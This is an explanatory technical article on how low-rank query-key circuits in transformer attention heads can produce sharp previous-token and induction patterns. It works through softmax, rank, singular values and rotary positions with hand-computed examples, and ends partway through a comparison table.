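# How previous-token and induction heads produce near-permutation attention from low-rank circuits

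## What are a query-key matrix, its rank and a near-permutation attention pattern?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head computes weights that sum to one over the positions it can draw on, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights.

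Many heads spread their weight over several positions, but some, including previous-token heads and induction heads, put almost all of it on one. In a previous-token head, each position attends mainly to the position just before it. An induction head continues repeated text. In the sequence A B … A, the second A attends to B, the token that followed the first A, and the head makes the model more likely to predict B again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) attributes this behaviour in small models to two heads in different layers, the earlier of which is a previous-token head. It adds that real heads show the behaviour imperfectly and to varying degrees.

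The sharpness of these heads is surprising because they compare positions through short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, uses 64 and accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba whose heads use 128, on prompts of 6,000 tokens. The scores for such a prompt form a 6,000 by 6,000 matrix, yet its rank, roughly the number of independent rows, cannot exceed 128. A perfect previous-token head would pick out a different column in almost every row, so its attention pattern would have a rank of 5,999.

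### One small head, worked through

Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. A head reads from it with three sets of learned weights. The query weights produce the vector a position uses to score other positions, the key weights produce the vector other positions use to score it, and the value weights produce the content it passes on.

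In a small example, the residual stream has three coordinates and the head has dimension one, so each query, key and value is a single number. The query is the sum of the first two coordinates, the key is the second coordinate, and the value is the third.

| Position | Residual stream | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 5) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
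| 4 | (3, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The score of one position for another is the first position's query times the second's key (with longer vectors, their dot product). These scores are the logits. Most models also divide them by the square root of the head dimension, which is 1 here. A causal mask then removes every score for a later position, since a model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token. Finally, softmax turns each row of scores into weights by raising e to the power of each remaining logit and dividing by the row's total. These weights are the attention pattern.

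| Query position | Logits for positions 1 to 4 | Logits left by the mask | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 4 | 0.018, 0.982, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 6, 3, 0 | 0, 6, 3 | 0.002, 0.950, 0.047, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 6, 3, 0 | 0, 6, 3, 0 | 0.002, 0.948, 0.047, 0.002 |

The weights in a row depend only on the differences between its logits. In the last row, the logit for position 2 is 3 higher than the logit for position 3, so position 2 receives e³, or about 20, times as much weight. To receive 95% of the weight when 999 other positions have equal logits, a position needs a logit about 9.9 higher than theirs. The required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of other positions, so longer texts require larger gaps.

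The query and key weights affect the attention pattern only through their product, the query-key matrix, or QK circuit. In this example its three rows are (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and placing it between the residual vectors of positions 4 and 2 gives the logit 6. The value weights similarly combine with a set of output weights, which write the head's result back into the residual stream, to form the OV circuit. At position 4 the weighted sum of the values is 4.75, close to the 5 stored at position 2. Changing the third coordinates of the residual vectors would change what this head copies without changing any attention weight. Elhage and colleagues stress this separation between the QK circuit, which determines where information comes from, and the OV circuit, which determines how it affects the position that receives it.

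### Why the logits have low rank

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. Every row of logits in the example is a multiple of (0, 2, 1, 0), so the rank is 1. With a head dimension of 64, each row of logits is the query's first coordinate times the list of all the keys' first coordinates, plus the query's second coordinate times the list of all their second coordinates, and so on for 64 terms. Every row combines the same 64 lists, so the rank cannot exceed 64, however long the text. Li and Yao (2026) note this limit for GPT-2 in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*. The limit also holds with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many newer models use to encode position, because RoPE rotates the queries and keys without changing how many coordinates they have.

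In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that a head whose dimension is at least the sequence length can produce any pattern of positive attention weights, provided the token vectors are linearly independent, and that a smaller head cannot always do so. Their counterexample has two tokens and a head of dimension one. The second token's vector is zero, so both its logits are zero and it must split its attention evenly, whatever the head's learned weights. They also reported that BERT-large's score on a question-answering test fell slightly, from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.45 with 32, when the same total dimension was divided among more heads.

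The theorem rules out some patterns for a small head, but not necessarily the one-step shift. Sparse patterns, in which each row has only a few sizeable weights, are much easier to approximate than arbitrary ones. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (2021) shows that a head dimension growing with the logarithm of the sequence length is enough to approximate sparse patterns, including causal ones. Small heads may need large logits to do this. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) argues that the logits must keep growing with the sequence length when the pattern has high rank.

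### Why exact rank says little about a causal pattern

Softmax works on each logit separately and does not preserve rank. The logits in the example have rank 1, but the attention pattern has rank 4, the maximum. The causal mask alone guarantees this. It leaves a triangular matrix, with zeros above the diagonal, and the softmax of a finite logit is never zero, so every entry on the diagonal is positive. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. A positive determinant means that the matrix has full rank and an inverse. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RankFormer*, give this proof, and *Kronecker Mask and Interpretive Prompts are Language-Action Video Learners* (2025) contains the same one. (Even without a mask, as Tang and colleagues show, logits of rank one can yield a pattern of full rank.)

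Full rank therefore does not show that a pattern is sharp or varied. In uniform attention, all logits are equal and position i gives weight 1/i to itself and to each earlier position. Such a head does not distinguish between tokens, yet its pattern has full rank. The pattern's determinant is 1/n! for n positions, which is 1/24 for four positions and less than one in three million for ten. An ideal shift has rank n − 1 because its first two rows are the same. A trained head's pattern keeps full rank however closely it approaches this ideal.

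### Singular values as a better measure

An attention pattern takes a list of n numbers, one per position, and replaces each with a weighted average of the list. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into n independent channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value, that scales its input. Exact rank is the number of channels with nonzero strength, so a channel with strength 0.001 counts as much as one with strength 1.

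Effective rank corrects for this. Cheng and colleagues define it as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to a chosen share of the total for all singular values; they use 95%. This total equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix, so it is easy to compute.

In a perfectly sharp attention pattern, each row has all its weight on one column. No two columns have a non-zero entry in the same row, so the columns are orthogonal and their lengths are the singular values. Each column's length is the square root of the number of rows with their weight on it.

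In the ideal one-step shift, position 1 has nothing before it, so it attends to itself. Position 2 also attends to position 1, which gives one singular value of √2. Columns 2 to n−1 each receive attention from one row, which gives n−2 singular values of 1. No row attends to the last column, so the remaining singular value is 0. If every row instead attends to position 1, the only non-zero singular value is √n. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) uses this case, an extreme attention sink, to show how singular values respond to concentration. The table compares patterns over four positions.

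| Pattern | Exact rank | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Each position attends to itself | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Ideal one-step shift | 3 | 1.41, 1, 1, 0 |
| The worked example | 4 | 1.66, 1.00, 0.04, 0.002 |
| Uniform attention | 4 | 1.27, 0.58, 0.31, 0.18 |
| Every position attends to position 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

In the worked example, three of the matrix's four rows have their largest entry at position 2. Only two of its singular values are non-negligible, so its effective rank is 2, compared with 3 for the shift.

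The ideal shift and uniform attention differ more as the sequence gets longer. At 1,024 positions, the squared singular values of the ideal shift add up to 1,024, and its effective rank is 972. For uniform attention, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,024, or about 7.5, so at most seven singular values can reach 1. Li and Yao show that the largest is between 1 and 2 and that the others decrease slowly without reaching zero. Without the mask, uniform attention would have rank one.

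Li and Yao also measured trained heads using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. An ideal shift over 1,024 positions has a stable rank of 512. The median for GPT-2's attention patterns at that length was 1.18, so near-shifts are far from typical of its heads. The result depends heavily on the measure, though. An entropy-based version of effective rank, which gives more weight to a long tail of small singular values, had a median of 314 on the same patterns.

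The singular values of the attention logits do not determine those of the attention pattern. Li and Yao give two logit matrices, each with a single non-zero singular value of 2 log n. The first has 2 log n in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere, while the second has the same value in every entry. With no mask, the first produces a pattern with two singular values that approach 1 as n grows, and the second produces uniform attention, which has rank one. The two matrices differ in the direction of their channels relative to the token positions, which the singular values do not capture.

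### What counts as a near-permutation

A permutation matrix has exactly one 1 in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. Under a causal mask, the only possible permutation matrix is the one where every position attends to itself. Position 1 can attend only to itself, which fills column 1, so position 2 must use column 2, and so on. Viganò and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of an attention pattern is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the columns as well as the rows sum to 1. In any causal head that attends to earlier positions, some columns must therefore receive more total weight than others.

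In a near-permutation pattern, almost every row puts nearly all its weight on one column, and different rows put it on different columns. The extreme sink meets the first condition but fails the second, because all its rows put their weight on the same column. Uniform attention fails the first. The ideal shift meets both conditions, except that its first two rows share a column.

A simple test for a previous-token head is to average the attention weight that each position gives to the one before it. Cheng and colleagues call this the average slash score at offset 1, after the diagonal line these weights form in a plot of the attention pattern. A score close to 1 implies a near-permutation, but their threshold for listing a head was only 0.1, so a listed head can still spread most of its attention elsewhere. They left the first four positions out of the average because early tokens attract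 unusually large weights.

Whether an induction head's attention pattern is a near-permutation depends on the text. Suppose a sequence of distinct tokens appears twice in a row. In the second copy, the first token attends to position 2, the second to position 3, and so on, so each row's attention falls on a different column, as in a shift. In the first copy, no token has an earlier match, so the definition of an induction head doesn't specify where those rows attend.

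## How can logits of rank one or two give a sharp one-step shift?

Softmax can produce an attention matrix of higher rank than the logits, as in the earlier example, and adding the same amount to every logit in a row doesn't change the result. So a head of dimension two can produce a one-step shift over a text of any length, and with a causal mask one dimension is enough. This requires large logits and very precise arithmetic.

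### What softmax does to rank

*SMYRF* (Daras, Kitaev and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-by-two example that does not depend on a causal mask. The logit matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) has rank one, since its second row is twice its first. Softmax turns these rows into (0.731, 0.269) and (0.881, 0.119). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the attention pattern has rank two.

The extra rank comes from the higher powers in the exponential, e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …. If the logit for positions i and j is aᵢbⱼ, the product of a one-number query and a one-number key, then the squared term contributes aᵢ²bⱼ²/2 and the cubed term aᵢ³bⱼ³/6. Each term is a rank-one matrix, but the matrices are generally not multiples of each other, so their sum can have a much higher rank. If all the queries differ and all the keys differ, the sum has full rank. Dividing each row by its total does not change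 the rank.

When the logits are small, the higher powers contribute little and the pattern stays close to low rank. *Scatterbrain* (2021) shows that when queries fall into clusters, the best approximation to the pattern is a low-rank matrix, a sparse matrix, or a sum of the two, depending on the softmax temperature, which divides all the logits.

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that softmax weights depend only on the differences between a row's logits, so logits of (1, 0) and (101, 100) give the same weights. Some models add learned constant vectors, called biases, to their queries and keys. A key bias adds the same amount to every logit in a row, so it has no effect on the attention weights, as *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) points out. A query bias can change the weights because the amount it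 adds differs from column to column.

A matrix whose entries are constant within each row has rank one, so adding or removing it changes the rank of the logits by at most one. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, subtracts each row's mean from its logits. The result has rank at most the head dimension plus one and gives exactly the same attention weights. Such a change can also lower the rank, so a head with only two dimensions can reproduce the attention weights of some rank-three logits.

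### Why an invertible pattern may still not be sharp

The pattern in the two-by-two example is invertible, but both its rows put most of their weight on the first column. Without a mask, every head of dimension one has a similar limitation. A positive query has its highest logit at the largest key and a negative query at the smallest, so apart from ties the row maxima fall on at most two columns. Multiplying the logits by a large number only concentrates the rows further on those columns. The pattern can remain invertible even as all but two of its singular values shrink towards zero.

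A second dimension removes this limit. A key can have the highest logit in a row, without a tie, only if it is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the keys. In one dimension the hull is a line segment with only two ends, but in two dimensions it is a polygon, and every key can be a corner. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) uses this polygon in an algorithm that approximates attention with two-dimensional keys in nearly linear time. The algorithm first centres the polygon at zero, which only adds the same constant to every logit in a row.

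*Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) proves that for any r from 2 to n, there are n-by-n logits of rank r whose softmax has rank n. The proof places n distinct points on a unit sphere in r dimensions and uses the dot product of each pair as a logit. A point's dot product with itself is 1, and with any other point it is less than 1, so each row has its maximum on the diagonal. Multiplying all the logits by a large enough number makes each diagonal attention weight exceed the rest of its row combined, which makes the attention matrix invertible. In the resulting head, each position attends mostly to itself. To get a one-step shift, position i can use the point of position i − 1 as its query.

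Wong calls the result somewhat artificial, because a computer cannot distinguish points that are too close together or handle arbitrarily large logits. Experiments in the same paper suggest how much requiring sharpness limits a low-rank layer. Wong trained small attention layers to memorise databases of facts and compared the estimated ranks of the layers and databases. When the most probable answer counted as correct, layers of rank up to 10 could memorise databases of rank 80. When the correct answer needed a probability of at least 95%, layers could memorise only databases of about one to two times their own rank. These ranks describe the layers' outputs, not their attention patterns, but the outputs pass through the same softmax function.

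### Squared distance

A direct way to build a previous-token head is to penalise each position by its squared distance from the target. For position i the target is i − 1, so the logit for position j is −b(j − (i − 1))², where b controls the sharpness. Multiplied out, this is

2b(i − 1)j − bj² − b(i − 1)².

Each of the three terms is a function of i times a function of j, and together they have rank three. The last term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. The other two fit in a head of dimension two, with (2b(i − 1), −b) as the query and (j, j²) as the key. The table shows the result for b = 5.

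| Query position | Logits left by the mask | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007 |
| 3 | 15, 20, 15 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 |
| 4 | 25, 40, 45, 40 | 0.000, 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 |

From the third row on, the current position and the one two steps back both have logits 5 lower than the previous token's, so each receives e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, times as much weight. The position three steps back has a logit 20 lower than the previous token's and receives almost no weight. The previous token therefore keeps 0.987 of the weight however long the text is. Raising b to 5.3 increases this to 0.99.

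The second coordinate of the query is the same at every position, so a query bias could supply it. Only the term 2b(i − 1)j depends on both positions, and it has rank one. However, the residual stream must contain both j and j², because the key weights are linear and cannot compute j² from j.

Some image models contain heads of this kind. In *ConViT* (2021), each head has a centre of attention at a fixed offset from the attending image patch. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) uses such heads to replace convolutional layers, which combine each pixel with neighbours at fixed offsets. A locality strength corresponds to b. When it is large, the head attends only to the pixel at its centre. These heads have an easier task than a previous-token head in a language model, because they receive the relative position of each pair as an input, while the previous-token head has to construct it from a separate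 query and key.

The drawback of the squared-distance head is that its logits are very large. At position 1,024, the target's logit is 5 × 1,023², or about 5.2 million, and the logits of its nearest competitors are only 5 lower. Counting positions from the middle of the text instead of the start reduces the largest logit to about 1.3 million without changing any attention weight.

### Points on a circle

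Let the key of position j lie at an angle of 2πj/n on a circle of radius R, so that all keys have the same length, and let the query of position i equal the key of its target, position i − 1. The logit for position j is then R² times the cosine of the angle between the target's key and the key of position j, which is largest at the target. The logit matrix has rank two because the queries and keys have two coordinates.

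With four positions, the keys are a quarter turn apart. At position 3, the logit for position 2 is R², the logits for positions 1 and 3 are zero, and the mask removes position 4. An R² of 5.3 is enough to give the previous token 99% of the weight.

Adding positions brings neighbouring keys closer together. The target's logit exceeds its neighbours' by R²(1 − cos(2π/n)), which is about 19.7R²/n² for large n. Keeping the leakage to 1% requires a gap of about 5.3. With 1,024 positions, R² must be about 280,000, so the radius is about 530. Doubling the length quadruples the required R², which is 9.6 million at 6,000 positions.

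*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a more general but less exact formula, showing that multiplying the logits by (ln(n − 1) − ln ε)/gap is enough to bring every weight in a row within ε of its ideal value of 0 or 1. For a circle of radius one with 1,024 positions and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 613,000, more than twice what is necessary. It is too large because the formula allows for every competitor being as close as the nearest one, and on the circle only two are.

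### One dimension and a causal mask

With a causal mask, even rank-one logits can produce a one-step shift. Let the query at position i be (−1)^(i−1), which alternates between 1 and −1, and let the key at position j be cj(−1)^j. For c = 2, the keys are −2, 4, −6, 8 and so on.

| Query position | Query | Logits left by the mask | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2, −4 | 0.998, 0.002 |
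| 3 | 1 | −2, 4, −6 | 0.002, 0.997, 0.000 |
| 4 | −1 | 2, −4, 6, −8 | 0.018, 0.000, 0.982, 0.000 |

Successive keys fall on opposite sides of zero, and each is further from zero than all the earlier ones. Among the keys visible from position i, the outermost on one side is therefore position i's own key, and the outermost on the other side is the key of position i − 1. The sign of the query selects the side with position i − 1, so that position gets the highest logit. The second-highest logit is usually at position i − 3 and is 2c lower. With c = 2, the weight on the previous token in long texts approaches 1 − e⁻⁴, or about 0.98.

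This head depends entirely on the mask. Without it, in a text of 1,024 tokens, every odd position would attend to position 1,024 and every even position to position 1,023. No trained model is known to use this arrangement, so it only illustrates how much the mask can contribute.

### Fewer dimensions require larger logits

The table compares these heads over 1,024 positions with two others, one that spaces its keys as evenly as possible on an ordinary sphere and one that gives each position its own axis. The squared-distance and alternating heads use the values of b and c above, and the rest have a leakage of about 1%.

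| Arrangement of keys | Head dimension | Needs a mask | Largest logit | Gap to nearest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 2 | No | 5.2 million | 5 |
| Circle | 2 | No | 280,000 | 5.3 |
| Sphere | 3 | No | About 900 | 6.4 |
| One axis per position | 1,024 | No | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Alternating line | 1 | Yes | 2,046 | 4 |

Going from a circle to a sphere reduces the largest logit about 300-fold, because points can be spaced much farther apart on a surface than on a curve. On a sphere in r dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(r−1)), and the logit gap is half the square of this distance. To keep attention sharp, the largest logit must therefore grow roughly as n^(2/(r−1)), which is n² in two dimensions, n in three and the square root of n in five. The alternating line does not follow this rule, because the mask removes the positions that would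 otherwise score higher than the correct one.

Large logits require precise arithmetic. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Near 280,000, consecutive bfloat16 numbers are 2,048 apart, so the circle's gap of 5.3 is lost to rounding. Near the alternating line's largest logits, they are 8 apart, which is still more than its gap of 4. The 32-bit format can represent all the gaps in the table, although its numbers are half a unit apart near 5.2 million.

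Large logits also require long vectors or large weights. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that the spread of a row, the difference between its highest and lowest logits, is at most twice the product of the largest singular value of the query weights, the largest singular value of the key weights, the length of the attending position's vector and the length of the longest vector it can attend to. Many transformers normalise these vectors just before attention, which limits their length, so larger logits have to come mostly from the weights.

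Heads with many dimensions and small logits are at the opposite end of the trade-off. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* proves that the dimension such a head needs grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The head's query and key weights are fixed, and it must be able to approximate any sparse attention pattern when given a suitable input. The proof uses random projections to compress the logits, and the wanted logits need to be only slightly higher than the rest.

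The constants in this theorem are large. If a pattern has a single non-zero weight in each row and column, and each unwanted weight must be less than 15% of the wanted one, the formula gives about 3,800 dimensions at 1,024 positions, which is more than the number of positions. Fewer dimensions were enough in the same paper's simulations, where a head of dimension 300 met this standard on a 512-position pattern. In twelve sets of simulations, over lengths from 512 to 3,072, the necessary dimension did grow logarithmically.

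A 15% limit on each competitor also does little to guarantee sharp attention when there are hundreds of them. To keep their total weight at 1%, the limit on each must shrink as the text gets longer, and the dimension in the formula then grows as the cube of the logarithm of the text's length. This doesn't show that a previous-token head needs so many dimensions, because the theorem covers every sparse pattern and the head has to produce only one.

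### Keeping the shift sharp in longer texts

If the logits in a row of n positions differ by at most δ, no position can receive more than e^δ/n of the weight. For a fixed δ, this limit approaches zero as the text gets longer. Veličković and colleagues prove that every attention head that covers the whole text eventually spreads its weight out in this way, provided the model's inputs come from a finite set and its layers are continuous functions. A circle of fixed radius loses its sharpness for this reason. The squared-distance head and the alternating line avoid this because their position coordinates, and hence their logits, grow without limit.

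Veličković and colleagues also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was correct 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the softmax temperature when attention was too diffuse raised its accuracy with 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

One later remedy, used in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), replaces softmax with α-entmax, which can assign weights of exactly zero, so a fixed logit gap is enough to keep attention on a few important tokens. Another, which *TabICLv2* (2026) describes in a short survey, keeps softmax but multiplies the logits by log n and by a number that each head learns.

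Multiplying by log n is not always right, however. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) contrasts this scaling with a model with random, normally distributed logits, where the threshold for concentrating attention on one token grows only as the square root of log n.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain such differences by how many positions have logits near the highest. For each gap t, they count the positions whose logits are within t of the highest, including the highest, and divide the logarithm of this count by t. The largest value of this ratio is the critical scale. Attention concentrates on one position when the multiplier on the logits is far above this scale, and does not separate the leading positions when the multiplier is far below it.

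For the squared-distance head, this method gives a critical scale of (ln 3)/b, because three positions, including the target, lie within a gap of b. This scale does not depend on length, so the head needs no adjustment for longer texts. For a circle of fixed radius, the gap shrinks as 1/n² and the critical scale grows as n², faster than any power of log n, so a multiplier of log n would not be enough.

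Hayase and Karakida also found no universal rule in their experiments. On texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat made its best predictions with a multiplier that grew roughly as log n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT-2-style model that learned a separate multiplier for each position, the best-fitting power was between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Logits in trained models

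Trained models have far smaller logits than these low-dimensional heads require. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread of the logits in every head. The spread averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78 in the 2B model, and averaged 5.82 and reached 32.74 in the 7B model. With 4,000 visible positions, a head with a spread of 5.69 can put at most about 7% of its weight on one position. With a spread of 14.78 it can put more than 99% there, so some heads had enough range to be sharp.

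None of the three constructions fits these measurements. At 4,000 tokens, the alternating line with c = 2 would have a spread of about 16,000, and the circle and squared-distance heads would need spreads in the millions. A head can work with smaller logits by using more dimensions, for example by combining several circles on which position advances at different speeds.

Not every trained attention pattern uses the rank that softmax makes available. Daras and colleagues examined all 144 heads of a BERT model and found that the singular values of most attention patterns fell exponentially, so low-rank matrices could approximate those patterns well. A minority of heads did not show this decay, and they were the same heads on both inputs tested. Daras and colleagues did not report what those heads attended to.

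A low-rank approximation can also capture most of the logits' squared size and still change the attention weights substantially. Lee measured logits in five language models on passages of 256 tokens, after removing the row means. In the median head of each model, ten singular components captured at least 90% of the squared size of the logits. Yet keeping only those ten changed the attention weights in an average row by a total of 0.31 to 0.46, where the maximum is 2, and in the worst row by 0.90 to 1.31. This can happen in the circle example because the gap that singles out the previous token is a tiny fraction of the logits' overall size.

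## How do sinusoidal and rotary positions point a head at the previous token?

The single circle in the previous section needed logits of about 280,000 to produce a sharp shift over 1,024 positions. Language models commonly represent position with many circles, each turning at its own speed. The original transformer added the coordinates of these circles to the token vectors, while many newer models rotate the queries and keys instead. Either way, a head can align the circles so that they all match only at the previous token. With 16 circles, logits of about 45 are enough.

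### Sinusoidal positions

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its sinusoidal positions. For each frequency w, the vector for position j contains the pair (cos wj, sin wj), a point on a circle of radius one at an angle of wj radians. The token vectors had 512 coordinates, enough for 256 frequencies. At the highest frequency, the point moves 1 radian per token, so it completes a full turn of 2π radians in about six tokens. At the lowest, a full turn takes about 60,000 tokens.

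Going from position i to position i − 1 rotates each point back by an angle equal to its frequency w. The same 2-by-2 matrix, with rows (cos w, sin w) and (−sin w, cos w), performs this rotation at every position. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because they expected this property to make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position. In their tests, however, learned position vectors gave nearly identical results.

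A previous-token head can have one such rotation block in its query-key matrix for each frequency, multiplied by a strength A. The block turns the attending position's point back by one step and takes its dot product with the point of position j. For points on a circle of radius one, this dot product is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w(i − 1)) cos(wj) + sin(w(i − 1)) sin(wj) = cos(w(i − j − 1)).

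With frequencies w₁, w₂, … and strengths A₁, A₂, …, the logit is therefore

A₁ cos(w₁(i − j − 1)) + A₂ cos(w₂(i − j − 1)) + ….

Every cosine equals 1 when j = i − 1, so the logit peaks at the previous token. At d positions from this target, the logit is lower by A₁(1 − cos w₁d) + A₂(1 − cos w₂d) + …. For a given d, this gap is the same everywhere in the text.

Each frequency adds two to the rank, as the single circle did. The heads in "Attention Is All You Need" had dimension 64, so one head could use at most 32 of the 256 frequencies in this way. It would also have to ignore most differences between tokens, because the model adds the position vector to the token vector, and any token information that the query and key weights pick up changes the logits.

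Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, avoid this interference by keeping positions in separate coordinates. They use rotation blocks to build a head that attends a fixed number of tokens back. They prove that in a text of n tokens, 2 ln n frequencies with a strength of 9(ln n)² each are enough to leave at most n^(1 − ln n) of the weight on other positions. For 1,024 tokens, this means 14 frequencies, a rank of 28 and a largest logit of about 6,000. The leakage is around 10⁻¹⁸, far less than necessary. The largest logit grows only as (ln n)³, while a single slow circle requires logits that grow as n².

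### Rotary positions

Su, Lu and colleagues introduced rotary position embedding (RoPE) in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle equal to its frequency times the token's position. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* says the main difference from sinusoidal positions is that they add a sine or cosine to each coordinate, whereas RoPE multiplies pairs of coordinates by a rotation. Rotating a query and a key by the same extra angle does not change their dot product, so position affects the logit only through the distance i − j. RoPE also acts in every layer, while Vaswani and colleagues added positions once, before the first layer.

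With RoPE, a head can find the previous token even if the residual stream contains no information about position. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction in which all tokens share one query vector and one key vector. The key is the query rotated forward by w, the angle RoPE adds per position. RoPE then rotates the query at position i by wi and the key at position j by wj, which puts the key at an angle of w(j + 1) from the original query. The rotated query and key line up when j = i − 1.

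The table shows this for a query at position 4, with a single frequency of 1 radian per token and a strength of 10. RoPE rotates the query to an angle of 4 radians.

| Position | Angle of its key | Angle between key and query | Logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −4.2 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5.4 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5.4 | 0.010 |

With more frequencies, the logit is the same sum of cosines as before. Each strength A is now the squared length of one pair of query coordinates, divided by the square root of the head dimension in models that scale their logits.

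With RoPE, however, the rank comes from the rotation. Before the rotation, every query has the same dot product with every key, so the matrix of these products has rank one and would give uniform attention if used directly as the logits. The rotation raises the rank to as much as twice the number of active frequencies. The learned weights only have to produce a fixed query and a fixed key, which they can do from any direction that all the residual vectors share. Biases could also supply these two vectors. A key bias has no effect on attention in a model without rotation, but it does with RoPE, which rotates it by a different angle at each position.

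### Why one frequency is not enough

The head in the table stops working at position 8. Its target is position 7, but position 1 is six tokens from the target, which at one radian per token is almost a full turn. Position 1's logit is therefore only 0.4 lower than the target's, so position 1 gets 40% of the attention weight and the target gets 59%.

In longer texts, the highest false peaks are closer in height to the true one. With a frequency of 1 radian per token, the gap at a distance of one from the target is (1 − cos 1)A, or 0.46A. At a distance of 44, the gap is only about 0.00016A, because seven full turns are 43.98 radians. Limiting the leakage to 1% then takes a strength of about 29,000. At a distance of 710, which is almost exactly 113 turns, the gap is less than two billionths of A. Over 1,024 tokens, this head would need a strength of about 2.5 billion, thousands of times more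 than the slow circle needs, even though it separates neighbouring positions far better.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) defines position aliasing as a query and key having the same logit at two different distances, even if only because of rounding. The peak at distance 44 usually meets this definition in bfloat16, where consecutive numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. The single-frequency head also shows what the paper calls position inversion, in which a query and key have a higher logit at a long distance than at a short one. Its logit is higher 45 tokens back than two tokens back.

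Adding frequencies removes the false peaks, because a distance that corresponds to a whole number of turns on one circle usually doesn't on another. The table gives the gap at several distances from the target for three frequencies, each with a strength of 1.

| Distance from target | 1 radian per token | 0.1 | 0.01 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.465 |
| 44 | 0.00016 | 1.307 | 0.095 | 1.403 |
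| 377 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 | 1.809 | 1.809 |
| 628 | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.051 |
| 710 | 0.000000002 | 1.309 | 0.315 | 1.624 |

The second frequency removes the peaks at 44 and 710 but not the one at 377, because that distance is close to a whole number of turns on both circles. The third frequency removes that peak. With all three, the smallest gap over 1,024 tokens is 0.051, at a distance of 628, which is near a whole number of turns on every circle. A strength of about 90 per frequency makes this gap large enough to keep leakage to 1%.

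*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that a number within a certain range can be identified from its remainders after division by several suitable numbers. It also argues that a model whose slowest frequency is 1/10,000 cannot distinguish positions about 62,000 tokens apart, because the slowest circle completes a full turn over that distance. That seems too strong, because the other circles may not be back at their starting points. In a head of dimension 128, the second-fastest circle turns by 0.866 radians per token, so after 62,832 tokens it is about two-thirds of the way through a turn.

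The next table compares four sets of frequencies over 1,024 tokens, each with about 1% leakage. The last set is the fastest 16 of the 64 rotary frequencies in a head of dimension 128, all at equal strength.

| Frequencies, in radians per token | Rank of the logits | Largest logit | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π/1,024 | 2 | 280,000 | 5.3 |
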